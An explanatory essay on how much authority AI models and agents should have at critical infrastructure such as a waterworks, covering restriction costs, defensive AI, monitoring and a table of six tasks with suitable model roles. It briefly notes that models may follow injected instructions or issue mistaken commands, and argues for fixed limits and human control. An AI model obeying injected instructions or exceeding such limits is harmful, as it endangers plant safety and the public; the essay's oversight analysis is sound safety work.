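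Manipulation is harder to eliminate, because attackers adapt to each new model and can use better models themselves. A low attack success rate is still valuable, but it doesn't justify letting a model issue a command that would be disastrous if a single attack succeeded.

Even if a model stopped making visible mistakes, engineers would still need a way to specify what it must do and check that it will do it, and they might not have one. If researchers develop one, owners should reconsider the restrictions. Until then, a better model may be a reason to ask for more advice, but not to remove the limits on its commands.

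### What restriction costs

Restricting models has costs, although they differ greatly between the four positions.

Many power plants and water utilities are losing skilled workers to retirement, as CyberScoop reports. An assistant that finds the right procedure or explains an alarm could help their replacements, and it needs no write access. Letting an agent run equipment could save more labour, but it would make the plant more dependent on the agent and give operators less practice.

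Lee raises the possibility that an AI supplier goes bankrupt or that a new owner withdraws the product. Plants already depend heavily on their main automation vendors. In the SANS survey reported by Zorz, 58% of respondents said they would be down within a year if theirs disappeared, and only 10% said they could operate indefinitely. The waterworks' operators can carry on if they lose an AI assistant, but if an agent has replaced the night operator, there may be nobody to take over when it is lost.

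Restricting a language model limits its help with alarm overload mainly in plants that allow it only exported data. A file copied out once a night is no help when 60 alarms arrive at once. But a one-way gateway can send out alarms as they occur without opening a path into the plant, and the model could then summarise them on a separate screen. The model might also make the overload worse, since its false warnings would give operators more to check.

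Waiting for a person to approve every defensive action could give an attacker time to do damage. Booz Allen's AI models reached the control zone of its test network much faster than plants notice intruders. According to Zorz, respondents detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years.

An automatic defence can also interrupt the plant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, describes an agent from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology that acts without approval. The agent, which isn't a language model, counts network packets, estimates how far an intruder has got, and chooses from a short list of resets, some of which restart a water tank's process. In tests on an imitation network, the best version did almost as well as an agent that could observe everything, but it relied on a description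 of the attacker's behaviour that a real plant wouldn't have.

Most defensive uses don't need control of the process. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that AI agents could develop protection for equipment so rare that only a dozen units exist. A model can do that work on copies of the equipment's software. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies have called for infrastructure operators to get wider access to defensive AI. Utilities could have that access and still keep models from writing to PLCs.

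Better monitoring also helps, and it does not require giving AI any control. Lee reports that companies with a comprehensive view of their OT networks detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry. The figures come from Dragos, and such companies may be better prepared in other ways, which could account for some of the difference.

Small utilities with few experts to ask may lose the most if language models are restricted. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) found in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that differences in money, staff and data strongly affect whether operators can adopt AI and manage its risks. A small waterworks with no control engineer could gain more from a good assistant than a large waterworks would.

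The same waterworks is also the least able to supervise an agent that can send commands. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or no passwords, or shouldn't have been on the internet. A utility that hasn't fixed these problems is unlikely to maintain a list of permitted commands, a monitor and an accurate simulation.

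Even the recommended restrictions can be difficult to apply. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that some old systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. At a plant with such systems, a read-only connector might still give an intruder a route to the controls. Vendors could help by selling an assistant with safe default settings and no write tools. Crichton and colleagues suggest that utilities share the work of vetting products, so that each utility doesn't need its own specialist.

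### Six tasks

A model's authority should depend on what could go wrong, whether staff could undo it, how long they would have to intervene, and whether a simpler tool would be enough. The table applies these criteria to six tasks at the waterworks.

| Task | Worst likely result | Can staff undo it? | Time to intervene | Simpler tool | Suitable role for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search manuals | An operator follows a wrong instruction | Yes, until somebody acts on it | Usually enough to read the source | Keyword search, though it may miss relevant passages | Search, and show the original page |
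| Summarise alarms | An operator misses the one that matters | Only if they find it in time | Minutes | Alarm priorities and grouping | Summarise, with urgent alarms always on screen |
| Draft PLC code | A fault affects every later fill | Yes, by restoring the old program | Days, if engineers test it before loading | Tested templates | Draft, with no ability to load the program |
| Propose a set point | An operator accepts a bad value | Yes, before the next fill | Often hours | A fixed schedule or formula | Propose, with reasons that the operator can check |
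| Change a set point | A fill runs until the switch trips | Yes, before the next fill | Five minutes once a fill passes 85% | A schedule in the PLC | Change it only within fixed limits, if a schedule won't do |
| Change a safety limit | The tank overflows with no automatic stop | Not after the overflow | Perhaps none, because the error is hidden | An engineer with a formal change procedure | None in making the change |

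Searching manuals is the easiest wider use to justify, because a model can find a passage even if the operator doesn't know the technical term, and it needs no live connection to the SCADA system. But a wrong answer about an urgent fault could do as much harm as a bad command, so the operator should see the original page.

With PLC code, the review and testing before an engineer loads the program matter more than whether the model had access to the plant.

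Changing a set point is the hardest case to decide. If the connector accepts only stop levels from 75% to 88%, no permitted value will make the tank overflow, even if the model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. A very low setting would leave less water in reserve, so engineers have to check that the town could manage with less. Requiring approval adds little protection within that range, so the agent could reasonably act alone. But if the aim is only to fill the tank when electricity is cheap, the PLC can follow a timetable and the waterworks doesn't need the agent.

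A safety limit is different because a mistake in it may have no visible effect until the limit is needed. A model can't reach the waterworks' level switch, but in a plant with a networked safety system, somebody could raise a trip level from 95% to 105%, and every normal fill would still end at 85%. The error might go unnoticed for years, until the PLC failed to stop the pumps. A model could help engineers find every document that mentions the limit before they change it, but the engineers should make the change themselves.
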